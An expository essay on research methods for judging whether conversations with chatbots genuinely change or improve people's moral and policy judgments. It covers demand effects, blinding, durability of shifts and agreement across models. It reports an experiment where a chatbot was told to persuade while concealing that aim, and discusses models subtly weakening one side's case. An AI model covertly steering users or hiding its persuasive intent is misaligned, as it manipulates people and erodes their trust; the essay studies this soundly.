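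Having the same model argue both sides gives its developer control over both cases. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that developers could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A slightly weakened case for the patient who came first would be much harder to notice than an outright refusal, because there would be no case from an equally skilled rival to compare it with. Human experts may not be able to write a more persuasive case than the model's, but a nurse or an ethicist who reads both sides can often tell when a good reason is missing.

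## Does the shift remain when raters cannot see what is being tested?

Raters who have just discussed the hospital's decision with model A roughly remember their earlier answers and know which side the model took, so when the same question comes up again they can guess why. Some may raise their rating because they think the researcher hopes for a rise, while others may leave it unchanged to avoid looking fickle. Blind re-rating hides these clues. There are four things to hide, and hiding each one weakens a different explanation of the shift.

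| Hidden from raters | How researchers hide it | Explanation it weakens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their earlier score | Changed names, a parallel case, filler tasks | They want to look consistent |
| The supplier's identity | The same neutral name and layout for every supplier | They trust or distrust the source |
| The supplier's intent | No mention of the side it favours | They resist or oblige a known persuader |
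| The link between the help and the re-rating | A second survey that seems unrelated | They give the answer they think the study wants |

### The earlier score

Raters can remember their old score even when it is no longer on the screen, so researchers also change the surface details of the case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names in their retest. A parallel case changes more than the names. Instead of a bed, the hospital might have one dialysis machine, and again give it to the patient more likely to survive rather than the one who has waited longer. Half of the raters should get the bed case first and half the dialysis case. If everyone rates the dialysis decision 4 points higher than the bed decision, ratings will seem to rise by 4 in one half and fall by 4 in the other, and these changes will cancel out in the average.

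Filler tasks, such as rating twenty unrelated cases, make it harder for raters to recall their first rating. At the end, researchers can ask them what that rating was. If most raters come within a few points of it, the blinding has failed.

Researchers disagree about how much the wish to look consistent matters. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who found little sign that asking a question both before and after a treatment distorts the treatment's measured effect. They recommended such designs whenever possible, and many researchers now cite their paper to justify using them. But the conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. The wish to look consistent may matter more for moral ratings, since reversing a moral judgment can be more embarrassing than changing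 one's mind about a policy.

### Who the supplier is and what it wants

Researchers can test the effects of hiding a supplier's identity and intent by revealing them to some participants and not to others. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 1,500 UK adults. It used 60 policy issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before, not moral cases. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

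Support rose by 12.6 points in the group that received no information about the chatbot and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Landes and colleagues had similarly found that people followed moral advice about equally whether they attributed it to a philosopher or a chatbot.

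The label may have failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% of them said afterwards that they had talked to one. Studies that try to hide a chatbot's identity in a live conversation should therefore ask raters what they think they were talking to.

A third group saw a card with the label and a quotation of the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order not to admit it was trying to persuade. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. After adjustment, the rise was 6.8 points smaller than in the group that saw the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Everyone used the same chatbot, and the server running it received no information about which card a participant had seen.

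Costello and colleagues found that warning people a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made little difference. The card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's later experiment revealed not only the chatbot's purpose but also its method and the order to conceal both. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot say which of these mattered. Learning that someone told the chatbot to hide its purpose may put people off more than learning the purpose itself.

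### Was the lost half steering?

The experiment does not establish that the lost points were steering or that the remaining 6.3 came from good reasons. Every group heard arguments for only one side, and a chatbot arguing the other side might well have moved the informed group the other way, so much of the remaining shift could also be steering. Some of the 6.3 points may have come from being asked twice, since the experiment had no group that chatted about something unrelated.

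A rater who learns that a chatbot was told to find facts for one side has good reason to stop treating the lack of opposing facts as evidence. Suppose the chatbot gives five facts in favour of a policy and none against it. If it chose from everything relevant, this suggests that the evidence favours the policy. If it was told to find facts in favour, this suggests very little, because someone could find five such facts for almost any policy.

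But the five facts are as true or false as they were before. In the hospital case, a rater loses useful information by dismissing accurate survival figures because model A's output was meant to persuade.

Participants who saw the instructions reported looking for flaws and silently arguing back more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not clearly angrier. This looks more like scrutiny than irritation. The researchers asked these questions after the final rating, so the answers cannot show that arguing back caused the smaller shift. People can also argue back against a good point as easily as a bad one.

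A better test would vary both the disclosure and the quality of the information. Suppose that with the intent hidden, accurate facts raise the hospital rating by 12 points and inaccurate ones by 8. If disclosure makes raters more discerning, those effects might fall to 11 and 2. If it makes them suspicious of everything, they might fall to 6 and 2. Distinguishing these patterns would take about 600 raters in each of the four groups, given the spread of changes assumed earlier. Using accuracy as the measure of quality avoids disputes over which moral arguments are strong, but it tests only how well raters judge facts.

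### The answer the researcher hopes for

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, because the treatment can reveal the answer the researcher wants. Raters who hear model A defend the hospital may guess that the researcher wants a higher score, and raters who hear model B criticise it may guess that the researcher wants a lower one. If each group moves its scores 3 points in the direction it guessed, the gap between the groups widens by 6 points. The supplier effect, which is half of that gap, then grows by 3 points even though no one was persuaded.

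Hiding the link between the conversation and the re-rating makes such guesses harder. Raters could talk to model A in a study described as a test of how clearly chatbots write. Four days later, they would receive a seemingly unrelated invitation to rate a dozen decisions by public services, including the one about the hospital bed. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes similar precautions in political science. One team disguised a study of racial attitudes as a survey about "people and places in the news", and another asked its key question only in the last of a series of surveys.

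Disguising the survey misleads participants, who should learn the truth afterwards, and the delay gives them time to forget what they heard. If the disguised rating is lower than an immediate one, the researcher cannot tell whether raters had been obliging or had forgotten. Another group should therefore re-rate the case openly after the same four days. If the effect is 10 points in the open survey and 9 in the disguised one, the raters' wish to please accounts for about 1 point.

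Researchers can estimate how large demand effects could be instead of trying to remove them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this by telling some participants that the experimenters expected a high answer and others that they expected a low one. If these open hints are stronger than any clue already in the study, the average answer people would give without any wish to please must lie between the two group means.

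In the hospital study, let H be a group's mean after the hint to answer high and L its mean after the hint to answer low. The effect of talking to model A, free of demand, then lies between

L(model A) − H(no information) and H(model A) − L(no information).

Suppose the hints produce means of 53.5 and 56.5 among model A's raters, and 40.5 and 43.5 among raters without information. The effect is then between 53.5 − 43.5 = 10 and 56.5 − 40.5 = 16 points. Ignoring sampling error, at least 10 of the 13 points are therefore not due to demand.

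The gaps of 3 points in this example are realistic. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues tested 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. Stating an expectation moved the high and low groups apart by 0.13 standard deviations on average, or about 3 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. A stronger message, "You will do us a favor if you" give more (or less) than usual, produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations, or 15 points. With gaps that large, the effect of model A could be anywhere from −2 to 28 points, a range too wide to be useful, so the hint should be only a little stronger than the clues people already have.

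The method fails if many people do the opposite of what the researcher hopes, but few seem to. In their *Online Appendix*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth count 7 such people among the 266 they encouraged to give more money away, and 180 who complied.

A greater worry for moral ratings is that the hint may change what people really think. A rater who reads "we expect people to find this decision more acceptable" may infer that the researchers know something about the case, and give a higher rating out of deference rather than politeness. The bounds would then measure the effects of both deference and politeness.

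### How large are demand effects?

Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. This made them more likely to guess the purpose of the experiment, but it did not make the results fit the hypothesis better. A 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis raised the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, but made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company.

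Many participants could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a researcher named Sood's objection that this inattention may explain the lack of demand effects. It can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five experiments reproduced their original effects, so participants were reading enough for the treatments to influence them. Still, someone who has spent ten minutes discussing a hospital bed is probably paying more attention than someone clicking through a survey, and is better able to guess what the researcher wants.

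In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis before a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to improve attitudes toward a group. Participants' beliefs about the hypothesis changed, but there was no evidence that their answers did.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* is less reassuring. It combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that explicit cues moved answers toward the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31), though the effects varied widely. The average shift is about 5 points on the hospital scale. Most studies do not tell participants the hypothesis, so their demand effects should usually be smaller.

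In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well where concerns remain. This seems right for a 13-point shift, but it is less reassuring for claims that an effect is zero. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) found that even strong demand did not reverse or eliminate the effects they studied, but in large online samples it could produce a small effect where there was none. A shift of 2 or 3 points shared across suppliers could easily arise this way.

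The disclosure experiment also provides some evidence, because its card told people which position the chatbot was promoting. If they had been changing their views to please the chatbot or its campaign, they should have moved further, but they moved half as far. They could still have been trying to please the researchers, since a card headed "Important" may have looked like a request to resist.

### Answers given out loud and in private

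Raters may also want to please other people in the room. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. In Moscow, 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, either alone or after hearing other answers, which went against common moral norms on 12 of the dilemmas.

Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Others heard recordings of a synthetic voice, presented as an AI, that gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. Participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form.

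Spoken answers differed from written ones in 56% of cases in the group with human company, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. Much of the agreement with the human majority was therefore only public, and researchers who recorded only spoken answers would have mistaken it for a change of mind.

By the researchers' index, the AI with reasons produced about as much conformity as the human majority and more than the AI without reasons. The index needs caution because the paper describes it as the distance from the control group's answers and treats a small distance as conformity, although someone who answers like the control group has resisted the AI. With about 41 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the human majority.

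Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons genuinely changed people's judgments and that the change may last. The matching private answers count against politeness, but deference explains them as well as persuasion does, because a person who trusts the AI has no reason to answer differently in private. The researchers did not ask participants again later, so their suggestion that the change may last is conjecture.

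### Scoring the reasons blind

To see whether a rater's thinking has improved, researchers may ask for written reasons and have judges score them. A judge who knows that a text comes from the model A group may read it more generously or more harshly. In blind scoring, the judges do not know the writer's group, whether the text was written before or after the conversation, or what rating went with it.

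The researcher first writes a scoring guide, which might give one point each for stating the survival figures correctly, mentioning their uncertainty and answering the best objection from the other patient's side. An assistant then removes phrases such as "the chatbot pointed out" and shuffles the texts. Two judges independently score each text and then guess which group it came from. Comparing their scores shows how far the results depend on the judge. With three groups and 200 texts, a judge should guess about 67 correctly by chance, so 85 correct guesses would suggest that the texts reveal the group.

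Blind scoring removes the judges' favouritism but not the supplier's influence on the text. A rater who repeats model A's best points will score well even without understanding them. Asking raters to give reasons about a parallel case that model A never discussed makes copying harder.

### Defending answers they never gave

Showing raters their new score and asking whether they stand by it also appears to be a weak test of reflection. Choice-blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly switch a person's answer and ask for the reasons behind it, suggest that a rater can endorse a score and explain it without having reflected.

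In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey that asked how much they agreed with 12 moral statements, about either general principles or current issues. When participants turned the page, glue on the clipboard peeled off a strip with some of the original statements. This exposed versions underneath in which two of the statements meant the opposite, while the participant's ratings stayed where they were. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

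The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their ratings. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original rating at least once.

Some participants may have noticed the reversal and kept quiet to avoid awkwardness, which would be a demand effect. Others may have misread the original statement and answered the reversed one sincerely. But neither explains well why so many people argued coherently for the reversed view. The experiment shows that a person's willingness to defend an answer is poor evidence of how they arrived at it. It doesn't show that people have no moral opinions, since many did catch a reversal.

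Raters in the hospital study who see a 55 and defend it may do so mainly because they believe it is their own score. A blind re-rating is a stricter test because they have to arrive at something near 55 again without seeing it. Researchers could also measure how informative endorsement is by showing some raters a false score as their own and explaining the deception afterwards. If raters defend a false 55 as readily as a real one, their endorsement provides almost no evidence about model A's influence.

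### Biases that raters have made their own

Suppose the hospital study takes all these precautions, and model A's raters still end 11 points above the no-information group, compared with 13 when raters could see what was being tested. A wish to please or to look consistent would then be a poor explanation for most of the shift. But model A gave the survival figures without their uncertainty, and raters who believed those figures will sincerely give a high rating however well the researcher disguises the question, so the shift may still result from steering.

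Swapping suppliers in the blinded study would show whether the shift depends on the model even when raters cannot see what is being tested. Suppose model B's raters end 18 points below model A's in the open study and 16 points below in the blinded one. Then nearly all of the gap reflects what the raters now think, which depends on which model they talked to.

Hiding the supplier's intent can even strengthen this kind of steering, because raters who do not know that model A favours saving the most lives have less reason to wonder what it left out. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had not seen the chatbot's instructions moved about twice as far as those who had.

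## What does it show if the shift lasts for weeks?

If model A's raters are still well above the no-information group at a two-week follow-up, many researchers would conclude, often reasonably, that the conversation really changed their minds. But the lasting shift doesn't show whether their judgment improved.

### Compliance, passing impressions and conviction

The reasoning behind follow-ups goes back to 1958, when the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished compliance from internalization. People who comply give the answer others want but privately keep their own view, while people who internalize an answer come to believe it. Citing Kelman, Lyu and colleagues argue that a shift that soon disappears is hard to distinguish from compliance. The shift may also have been a passing impression, such as the effect of a vivid example that raters forgot within days.

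Much of the effect of a short conversation can disappear quickly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) randomly assigned 1,104 Democrats to a five-minute chat about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about environmental policy. The chat about Republicans made participants feel warmer toward them, but most of that effect was gone a week later.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, about 69% of participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 may have come from a wish to please,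 or from real persuasion that people later forgot or that other information outweighed.

### Opposite changes that both lasted

The experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which participants talked to either a rule-minded or an outcome-minded model, shows why a lasting shift need not be an improvement. Two weeks after the conversations, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas alone. The group that had talked to the rule-minded model still scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than the other group on concern for rules, down from 0.90 immediately after the conversations. The outcome-minded model's group still scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on concern for outcomes, down from 0.98.

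The models therefore pushed people in opposite directions on the ten incongruent dilemmas, where a harmful act brings about a greater good. Both effects were still present two weeks later, although at most one of them could have moved people toward the right answer.

Both groups could have improved in another way, if each came to appreciate a principle it had neglected. On the ten congruent dilemmas, where both principles condemn the harm, both models may even have pushed people toward the right answer. But showing this kind of improvement would take evidence about how well participants understood the principles, and the two-week delay tested only whether the changes lasted.

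Lyu and colleagues infer that participants internalized the models' arguments, but participants may have internalized only the verdicts. Someone who accepts a recommendation out of deference can later hold the view sincerely, without remembering any reason for it.

The researchers also suggest that the change in concern for outcomes lasts better than the change in concern for rules. Only the decline in concern for rules was statistically significant, but the two declines were similar, at 0.23 for rules and 0.16 for outcomes on the standardised scales, and the researchers report no test of the difference.

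### True corrections can fade too

If raters return to their earlier judgments after a conversation, the conversation may still have improved their judgment for a while. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes an experiment on misconceptions about psychology, where the researchers knew the right answers. Participants talked to an AI tutor that corrected a misconception they held, read a textbook passage, or had a neutral chat with an AI. The tutor's advantage over the neutral chat shrank over two months, even though its corrections were still true.

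An advantage can also shrink without people going back to their old beliefs, because the comparison group can change too. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 375 participants who had rated their belief from 0 to 100. Belief was 36.6 points lower in the tutor group than in the neutral group immediately after the conversation, and 20.8 points lower two months later. Over those two months, belief rose by 6.0 points in the tutor group and fell by 9.8 in the neutral group, so the neutral group's change accounted for about 62% of the lost advantage.

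Part of the neutral group's fall may be regression to the mean, because the experiment targeted the misconception each person had rated highest. Dropout makes the 62% uncertain as well. After two months, 80% of the neutral group returned, compared with 88% of the tutor group. If the people who dropped out of the neutral group believed the misconception much more strongly than the analysis assumed, the share could be as low as 39%.

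The same thing could happen in the hospital study. If model A's raters fall from 55 to 51 over two weeks and the no-information group rises from 42 to 46, the gap shrinks from 13 points to 5. Only half of the 8-point drop comes from model A's raters moving back toward their earlier view. Researchers therefore need to follow up the no-information group too.

The table compares how much of the immediate effect remained in several studies. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up one of their 2025 experiments after a month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether a conversation with an AI could make people more willing to accept that their beliefs may be wrong.

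| Study | What researchers measured | Delay | Share of the effect left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Warmth toward the other party | 1 week | Less than half |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for rules | 2 weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Concern for outcomes | 2 weeks | 74% |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
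| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Belief in a misconception | 2 months | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The studies differ too much in their measures and delays to be ranked, but the true corrections did not obviously outlast the opposed moral leanings. The humility result is encouraging because humility is usually good, but a conversation that made people more arrogant to the same degree could have had an equally lasting effect. The humility estimate is also less precise than "about 100%" suggests, since the data are compatible with losing nearly half of the effect.

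### A chatbot that pushed ratings toward the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* claims that a chatbot's effect on moral ratings lasted and grew. Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly.

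Participants rated each act, spoke with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a different chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

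The chatbot tried to lower a person's first rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The chatbot had tried to raise the ratings of only 26 of the people who returned.

| Ratings | First | After the chat | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed up (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed down (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
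| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The means moved in the directions the chatbot was pushing. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if everyone ignored the chatbot.

The regression formula gives a rough idea of how large that movement could be. The returning participants' mean first rating was 6.06. With the retest correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, the expected changes are

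pushed up: 0.34 × (6.06 − 3.19) ≈ +1.0,

pushed down: 0.34 × (6.06 − 7.48) ≈ −0.5.

The observed changes right after the chat were +1.25 and −0.5, so regression to the mean could explain most of the first and all of the second. But if the correlation were 0.85, regression would predict changes of only +0.4 and −0.2.

The 0.66 correlation comes from different material, sacrificial dilemmas that people rated twice, about a week apart. Teng and colleagues' participants gave their second rating after five minutes, when most could probably remember the first, so a correlation of at least 0.85 is more plausible for the immediate change. For the change over two weeks, 0.66 may be closer, in which case regression would explain roughly two-thirds of the observed +1.5 and −0.7.

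The neutral chats do not rule this out when the analysis pools all their ratings, because regression raises low ratings and lowers high ones, and the two effects largely cancel. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same problem. It counts any movement toward the middle as persuasion for the acts the chatbot discussed, while upward and downward movements offset each other for the acts with neutral chats.

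Teng and colleagues ran a separate check for regression to the mean, splitting the neutral-chat acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Between the first and second ratings, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change moved significantly. This is fairly good evidence that the immediate effect was more than regression.

The check is less reassuring about the next two weeks, when the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell (p = 0.005) while those the chatbot had already lowered showed no significant further change. The researchers attribute the neutral ratings' fall to regression and conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of it. But if only the neutral ratings fell, the gap between the two sets narrowed. The researchers do not report how the two sets of high ratings compare in their change from first rating to follow-up, which is needed to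 measure how much of the effect remained. There may well be a lasting effect, but its size is unclear.

The evidence that the effect grew is weak. The standardised effect sizes increased, for example from 1.58 to 2.07 (abstract) or 2.27 (results section) for the ratings pushed up. But a direct comparison of the immediate and later ratings found no significant difference for those pushed up (p > 0.999) or down (p = 0.691). The ratings pushed down fell by another 0.17 points over the two weeks, but so did the neutral-chat ratings.

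Randomizing the direction of the push for each rating would largely solve the problem. Ratings pushed up and ratings pushed down would then be equally prone to regression to the mean, and the difference between them would show the chatbot's influence.

### What can happen between the ratings

Dropout can make a shift seem more durable than it is. Suppose 100 of model A's raters average 55 right after the conversation. Thirty of them, who average 40, feel manipulated and do not return. The other 70 average about 61, so the group's rating seems to have risen by 6 points even though nobody changed their mind. Comparing the 70 with their own earlier ratings removes the false rise, but the result describes only the people who did not feel manipulated.

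Equal return rates across conditions are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still leave each group. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reweighted their data and calculated how far dropout could have changed the result. The AI's advantage over human persuaders remained in both checks. Dropout is less of a concern in Teng and colleagues' study, because each participant had both kinds of chat and the six who left were missing from both conditions.

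Raters also keep learning between sessions. Random assignment balances the influence of a news story about hospital beds across groups, but the conversation can change what raters look up. Someone who talked to model A may search for survival statistics or ask another chatbot about the case. The later rating then reflects both model A's direct effect and the effect of whatever it prompted the rater to find. Asking raters about this at the follow-up helps researchers interpret the rating. Excluding everyone who looked something up would be a mistake, because the conversation may have affected who did so.

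Some participants may also have remembered their last answer and repeated it to be consistent. The studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues used the same cases in every session, so by the last one participants had already judged each case twice. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this effect, but people may remember a judgment they discussed at length with a chatbot better than one they ticked on a questionnaire.

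An effect can also appear only after a delay. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on a political issue. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and a few wrote an essay alone. Two weeks later, 350 of the 527 returned for a second session on another issue.

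People who argued for their own view with the chatbot became less hostile toward their political opponents, but this change had disappeared by the second session. Among people who argued against their own view, scores for the general tendency to take other people's perspectives did not change significantly during either session but rose slightly between the two.

Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence as people forget their reason for discounting it. When participants argued against their own view, the chatbot defended that view eloquently, which may have made their arguments seem weak at first. Later they may have remembered their own arguments better than the chatbot's.

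The result is worth following up but does not establish an effect. The researchers had not planned the analysis and did not adjust for the number of tests they ran. A third of participants dropped out, with women and Republicans more likely to leave, and the comparison group of people who had not used a chatbot had only ten members.

Sleeper effects could weaken warnings about a supplier's intent over time. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions moved only half as far as those who didn't. If they forget the instructions sooner than the chatbot's claims, their ratings could rise in the following weeks. A study that measured ratings only on the day of the conversation would then overstate how well the warning protects people.

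### Harder questions at the follow-up

Researchers can learn more from a follow-up if they do more than repeat the original question, for example by using new cases that someone who understood the reasons would answer differently from someone who remembers only the verdict. In a new hospital case, the patients' chances of survival could be 52% and 50% instead of 70% and 20%, with the second patient having waited much longer. A rater who learned that large differences in survival matter should approve less of favouring the first patient here, while one who learned only that hospitals may ignore the queue will probably approve as before.

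Studies outside morality suggest that good performance with a chatbot does not always carry over to new cases. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged information more accurately with a chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items declined over the four-week study. Fatigue may explain some of the decline. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, changes of opinion did not spread to three issues that the conversation had not covered.

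Researchers can also ask raters which reasons they remember, preferably after the final rating so that the question doesn't affect it. If those who remember the survival figures are still at 55 and the rest have fallen to 45, remembering the facts may have kept their ratings from falling. But people who remember more may simply have paid more attention, or have liked the conclusion from the start. Forgetting the reasons also doesn't make a judgment bad, since people often keep a sound conclusion long after forgetting the argument for it.

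An experiment can test the role of forgetting more directly by giving half of the returning raters, including half of the no-information group, a short reminder of the survival figures without any recommendation. If the reminder brings model A's raters from 48 back to 55 but barely moves the no-information group, forgetting probably explains much of the earlier decline. If it moves both groups equally, the reminder is persuading people afresh.

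In the most demanding follow-up, raters first judge the case again, which gives the ordinary measure of persistence. They then read a new opposing argument, for example that doctors' survival estimates are often wrong in an emergency, and give a final rating. If ratings fall from 52 to 43 among model A's raters but only from 47 to 45 among raters who originally heard both sides, model A's effect probably depended on leaving that fact out.

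Model A may have made its raters stubborn, so standing firm against an objection is not always a good sign. Some raters should therefore get an irrelevant objection instead, such as a complaint about the hospital's car park. Raters who are weighing reasons should respond more to the objection about survival estimates. If raters ignore both objections, or yield equally to both, they may have held their rating for two weeks without being able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

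## If different suppliers lead to the same answer, is that answer better?

Suppose the researcher replaces model B with five popular chatbots, and the raters who use each one end up at about 55, as model A's raters did. How strongly this agreement supports 55 over the 42 that raters give without information depends on whether all six suppliers could have made the same mistake.

### Three kinds of convergence

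Final ratings converge when groups with different suppliers end at about the same score. Random assignment gives the groups about the same starting score, so they would converge even if the chatbots had no effect. The agreement is informative only because the groups end well away from the no-information group.

Suppliers can also agree on the direction of the shift but not its size. If raters using the six chatbots end up at 46, 48, 51, 53, 55 and 60, their final ratings differ by up to 14 points, but all six are above 42. If each chatbot were equally likely to push ratings up or down, all six would push the same way only about 3% of the time. This would support the modest claim that unaided raters give survival chances too little weight, but it wouldn't show how much weight is right.

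Convergence is most striking when raters start far apart, say at 10 and 90, and end close together. A single supplier can cause even this by pulling everyone toward its own view. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a developer trains an AI toward fixed values, and the AI then moves each user part of the way toward them. Suppose it moves ratings 30% of the way toward 60. A rater at 10 goes to 25 and one at 90 goes to 81, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 56. If the AI favoured 20 instead, the raters would go to 13 and 69, and the gap would again be 56, so it shrinks by the same amount whether or not the AI's view is good.

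Regression to the mean also brings the highest and lowest raters closer together, but it doesn't reduce the spread of the whole group, because other raters move to the extremes. Researchers should therefore look at the standard deviation of all the ratings, not just at the raters who started at the extremes. The best evidence of convergence comes from raters who started far apart, heard from different suppliers and still ended close together.

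### Why agreement counts as evidence

Take a yes-or-no question of fact in the hospital case, where both answers seem equally likely at first and each supplier is right 70% of the time. If three suppliers make their mistakes independently and all give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

If six suppliers independently give the same answer, the probability that it is right is more than 99%. But if all six took the answer from the same textbook, their agreement is no more evidence than one supplier's answer, and the probability stays at 70%.

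Suppliers can share mistakes without copying each other. Models trained on much the same text may all omit a consideration that rarely appears in it, so a shared bias can pass a convergence check.

Agreement between suppliers is stronger evidence when their known leanings favour different answers. Model B favours first come, first served, so if its raters had also ended above 42, that would have been better evidence for a higher rating than the same result from a second model that favours saving the most lives.

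### Six chatbots and four deliberative polls

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues compared chatbots with each other and with a very different source of influence, the deliberative poll. They argue that the poll is a good standard for three reasons. People can accept the process as fair without agreeing on which way opinions should move. Participants hear from opponents and competing experts, so they learn facts and arguments they would otherwise miss. And any who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise as good.

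The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 Americans, who each rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, using a scale from 0 to 10. Three-quarters discussed their topic with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest chatted with a model about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone, and told them not to reveal their names.

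For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in ratings after the conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. The two were positively associated, both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). They found no such association after the travel chats, which makes it less likely that chatbot use alone explains the result. But the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

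This agreement is more informative than agreement among six chatbots, because a weekend of discussion with strangers and ten minutes with a chatbot have little in common. The two methods are not fully independent, though, because the experts who wrote the briefings may lean the same way as the models' training text, which may even include reports of the polls' results.

Average opinion moved in similar directions under the two processes, but only the polls brought participants closer to each other. The standard deviation of ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not clearly change with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do. However,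 the rise in standard deviation was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

### No difference is not the same as no bias

Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences between the six models on each of the 12 topics. Only one topic, targets for cutting emissions, showed a difference (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. With 12 tests, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 11% of the time.

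The study was large overall, but only about 43 people discussed any given topic with any given model, which is a small sample for comparing models. The size of the individual changes suggests that, for a single proposal, the study could reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least 0.7 to 1 point on the 0–10 scale, equivalent to 7 to 10 points on the scale of the hospital example. Testing several proposals together helps somewhat, but the models could still have differed by amounts that would matter. Claiming that they had the same effect would have required an equivalence test.

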